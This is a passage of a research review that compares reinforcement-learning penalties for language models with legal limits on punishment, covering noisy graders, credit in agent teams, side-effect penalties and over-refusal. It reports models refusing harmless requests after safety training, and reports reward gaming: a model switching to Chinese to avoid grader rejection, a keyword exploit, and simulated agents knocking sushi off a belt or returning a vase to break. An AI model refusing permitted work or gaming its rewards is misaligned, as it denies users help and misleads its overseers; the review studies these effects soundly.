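A developer could avoid penalising correct steps by never penalising anything. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* by setting every negative advantage to zero. One small mathematics model's average performance was 1.3 per cent lower than with ordinary GRPO.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models only on their wrong answers. Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model, then solved 94.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9 per cent after GRPO. Training it only on its right answers did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty moves probability from the wrong answer to the alternatives, and that more goes to those that were already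 more probable. This works well if the model already has good alternatives, but it adds little that is new.

Penalising wrong answers can also make similar right answers less probable. Deng and colleagues found that after a single GRPO update, some right answers became less probable, or hardly more probable. This happened most where the wrong answers were nearly correct, or had the right result in the wrong format. Reducing the penalty on the tokens that caused this improved performance in models of several sizes. Their results support penalising wrong answers, but penalising some parts of them less than others.

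### Graders that reject right answers

In the examples so far, the grader correctly identified the wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is 448/15625. A model gave the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, and the grader marked it wrong because it was not written as a fraction. The grader made this kind of mistake on 52 of 500 answers and never accepted a wrong one.

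Suppose this happens to one of the two right answers in the group of eight. The mean reward falls to 0.125, and the rejected answer gets −0.38 instead of +1.73. The six wrong answers also get −0.38, a lighter penalty than before, and the other right answer gets +2.65. If the grader rejects both right answers, all eight rewards and advantages are 0, so no answer gets a penalty, but the model learns nothing from a question it answered correctly twice.

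*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to check 226,000 answers that a widely used grader had rejected. Both models judged 38.5 per cent of them to be right. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models about only one. During training, about 20 per cent of all answers were right but rejected by the grader. Early in training, the grader rejected every answer to half of the questions, though only about 35 per cent of the questions had no right answer.

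Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader error. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, and its mistakes are otherwise random, then they multiply the average learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

This has the same form as the economists' condition for deterrence. A wrong answer is penalized with probability $1 - \rho^+$ and a right one with probability $\rho^-$, so $J$ is how much being wrong raises the chance of a penalty. Learning slows as $J$ falls, stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when $J$ is negative.

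Png's model treats wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally damaging, and so does this formula. In practice, accepting wrong answers seems to be worse than rejecting right ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, models learned to write code from graders with $J = 0.3$. They scored 14.6 when the grader mostly accepted wrong answers and 16.0 when it mostly rejected right ones. Models trained with a grader that made no mistakes scored 20.8.

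It matters even more whether the model can learn to cause the mistake. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.85 per cent after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30 per cent. In another study, a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's success rate from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. Models can also learn to avoid undeserved penalties without getting better at the task. One began to answer in Chinese because its grader rejected answers in English.

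Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though the formula implies that the model should have learned nothing, because $J$ is zero when rewards are random. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the algorithm strengthened useful habits the Qwen model already had or whether the model had seen the test questions before.

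### Teams that share a reward

Some developers train several models to work together, such as a planner that decides how to solve a problem and a solver that carries out the plan. If both receive the team's reward, the planner gets a penalty whenever the solver miscalculates. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), shared rewards can also encourage free-riding, because an agent that contributed nothing is still rewarded when the team succeeds.

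The usual remedy is counterfactual credit, which scores an agent by the difference its action made. One version compares the team's results with and without the agent. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent also changes what the others read, so this comparison measures the value of having the agent there rather than the value of what it wrote. They instead go back to the moment before the agent's message, substitute a different message, and let the rest of the team finish.

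Suppose that the planner writes a good plan and the team fails. The developers run the solver four times from this plan and it succeeds three times, a rate of 0.75. They then try three other plans that the planner might have written, and these succeed at rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The planner's credit is

$$0.75 - \frac{0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25}{3} \approx 0.42,$$

so it gets a reward for its part in a failure.

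Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team in this way, using four runs for each, and compared the rankings with those from sixteen separate runs. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a model trained to predict each message's value, it was only 0.29. The team also scored 8.28 points higher on a mathematics test when trained with this kind of credit than with the better of two rival methods.

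The method requires a complete record of everything that could affect the result. This is possible when agents communicate only in text, but not when they act in an outside world that nobody can reset. A court, for example, cannot replay a robbery without the defendant. The method also requires many runs. A developer with only eight runs for a problem with five decisions has fewer than two for each decision, so she cannot compare alternatives at all of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one method that estimated counterfactual credit for single messages, an earlier version of the one Chen and colleagues describe.

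A planner can contribute to a bad result without being at fault, like the bank clerk who innocently mentions that the alarm is broken. Suppose the solver is weak and handles a crude plan better than a correct but difficult one. The planner then gets a penalty for writing the correct plan. It may still learn the right lesson from the penalty, because the developers want plans that this solver can use.

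Counterfactual credit can also miss real faults. Suppose a team withdraws an answer only if two checkers both object, and both nearly always approve. When they approve a wrong answer, changing one checker's message would almost never get the answer withdrawn, so each checker gets hardly any blame. A shared penalty would at least fall on both.

### Changes the agent did not cause

Developers may also want to penalise an agent for damage that they did not think to forbid, such as breaking a vase while it carries a box across a room. One way to do this is to subtract a penalty for how much the world has changed. If $r$ is the reward for the task, the agent receives

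$$r - \beta\,d(s, s'),$$

where $d$ measures how far the present state $s$ is from some baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ determines how much this matters. The difficulty is choosing the baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed what can go wrong if the baseline is the agent's starting state. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can do this equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. The agent gets a penalty if the customer eats the sushi, because that changes the world irreversibly, so the agent learned to knock the dish off the belt.

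The agent interfered under two ways of measuring change, but not under a cruder one based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state. Because the belt kept moving, the agent could never return, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, and it had no reason to interfere.

The remedy was to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer gets a penalty for it. But this baseline can cause a different problem, as in another simulation where the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change and brings a penalty. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

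Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by asking at each step what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. They also projected the consequences forward, so an agent that puts a vase on the belt gets a penalty before the vase reaches the end.

The results still depend on what counts as doing nothing. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

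Later researchers kept the baseline and tried to improve the rest of the method. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the baseline filters out bad outcomes the agent did not cause, but leaves open how to choose the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight $\beta$ with one that adjusts while the agent works, which gives guarantees about how often the agent will break its limits. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language models by testing finished models, not by training them.

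*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to use such a penalty with language models. Agents from different teams could do each other favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of trap favours that harmed it from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The penalty also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Telling agents which piece of code had broken another team's tests seemed to help them keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do it.

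### Refusing harmless requests

A penalty can suppress good conduct even if it falls only on bad conduct. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests often begin to refuse harmless ones that sound similar. A model that has learned not to help anyone kill a person may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this effect in three models. After safety training, two of them resisted more than 90 per cent of attempts to obtain harmful answers and the third resisted more than 75 per cent, but the models also refused more than 20 per cent of requests that only seemed harmful. The researchers traced these refusals to how similarly the models processed the two kinds of request throughout training. An update that makes a model refuse one request also affects its response to others it processes similarly.

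*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a related explanation. Harmful requests contain harmless words and phrases as well as harmful ones, and the model learns to treat both as signs that it should refuse. The paper proposes accounting for these triggers during safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier methods and finds that one made models refuse fewer harmless requests but protected little against harmful ones, while the other protected well but often made models refuse many more harmless requests.

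These experiments do not show exactly what negative rewards do, because much of the training had models copy example refusals. But in GRPO, penalising a wrong answer can also make a right one less probable because the two are similar, so negative rewards for harmful answers could plausibly have the same effect on similar harmless ones.

Better grading would not solve this problem. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models may reject harmless requests even when every label in their safety training was correct. A rule against penalising the innocent would not help here, because nobody penalised a harmless answer. The nearest legal parallel is Kaplow and Shavell's surgeon, who gives up useful work for fear that a court will mistakenly send her to prison. The model, however, refuses because training has changed its responses to more requests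 than anyone intended.

### How the restrictions on punishment apply to training

The comparison between training methods and restrictions on punishment is an inference, since none of these works makes it. The causal restrictions have the clearest counterparts in training. Farrell and other self-defence theorists allow the state to harm only people who helped to create a danger. Designers who use counterfactual credit similarly try to blame an agent only for the difference it made, and those who use a do-nothing baseline try not to penalise it for changes that would have happened anyway. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* comes closest to stating such a restriction, since it explains its baseline by saying that outcomes the agent did not cause do not count against it.

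Sorensen's condition, that the crime must cause the verdict, is easier to satisfy and so gives less protection. In GRPO, the answer always causes the grader's verdict. When the grader rejected 0.028672, the answer caused the rejection by its format, not by any mistake. The condition would help only if it required that a fault cause the verdict.

Restricting the definition of "penalty" to low scores for faulty answers would not help. The right answer that got −0.38 would then have received no penalty, but it would still become less probable. Appealing to the rules of the institution does not help either, because the algorithm followed its rules exactly when it turned the grader's mistake into −0.38.

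Requiring a penalty to depend on the person's choice corresponds to comparing actions under one policy. GRPO does this by comparing several answers from the same model to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others, so giving every answer the same penalty has no effect.

But this protects only whole answers. In the sum that went wrong, the model would have avoided the penalty on "20" if it had added 3 correctly afterwards. The penalty therefore depended on the later addition, not on the step that received it. The man who walked home by the river without an alibi was in the same position. Finding the first wrong step, or replaying the task from each step, would bring the penalty closer to the mistake.

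A developer has a reason to accept these restrictions that does not apply to the officials in Carritt's example. Penalizing a correct step makes the system worse at its task, even if everyone believes the step was wrong. She therefore does not need a separate principle of fairness to want penalties to fall on real mistakes. But this reason is only as strong as the effect on learning, so if a better grader cost more than the improvement was worth, she would keep the one that sometimes marks correct answers wrong.
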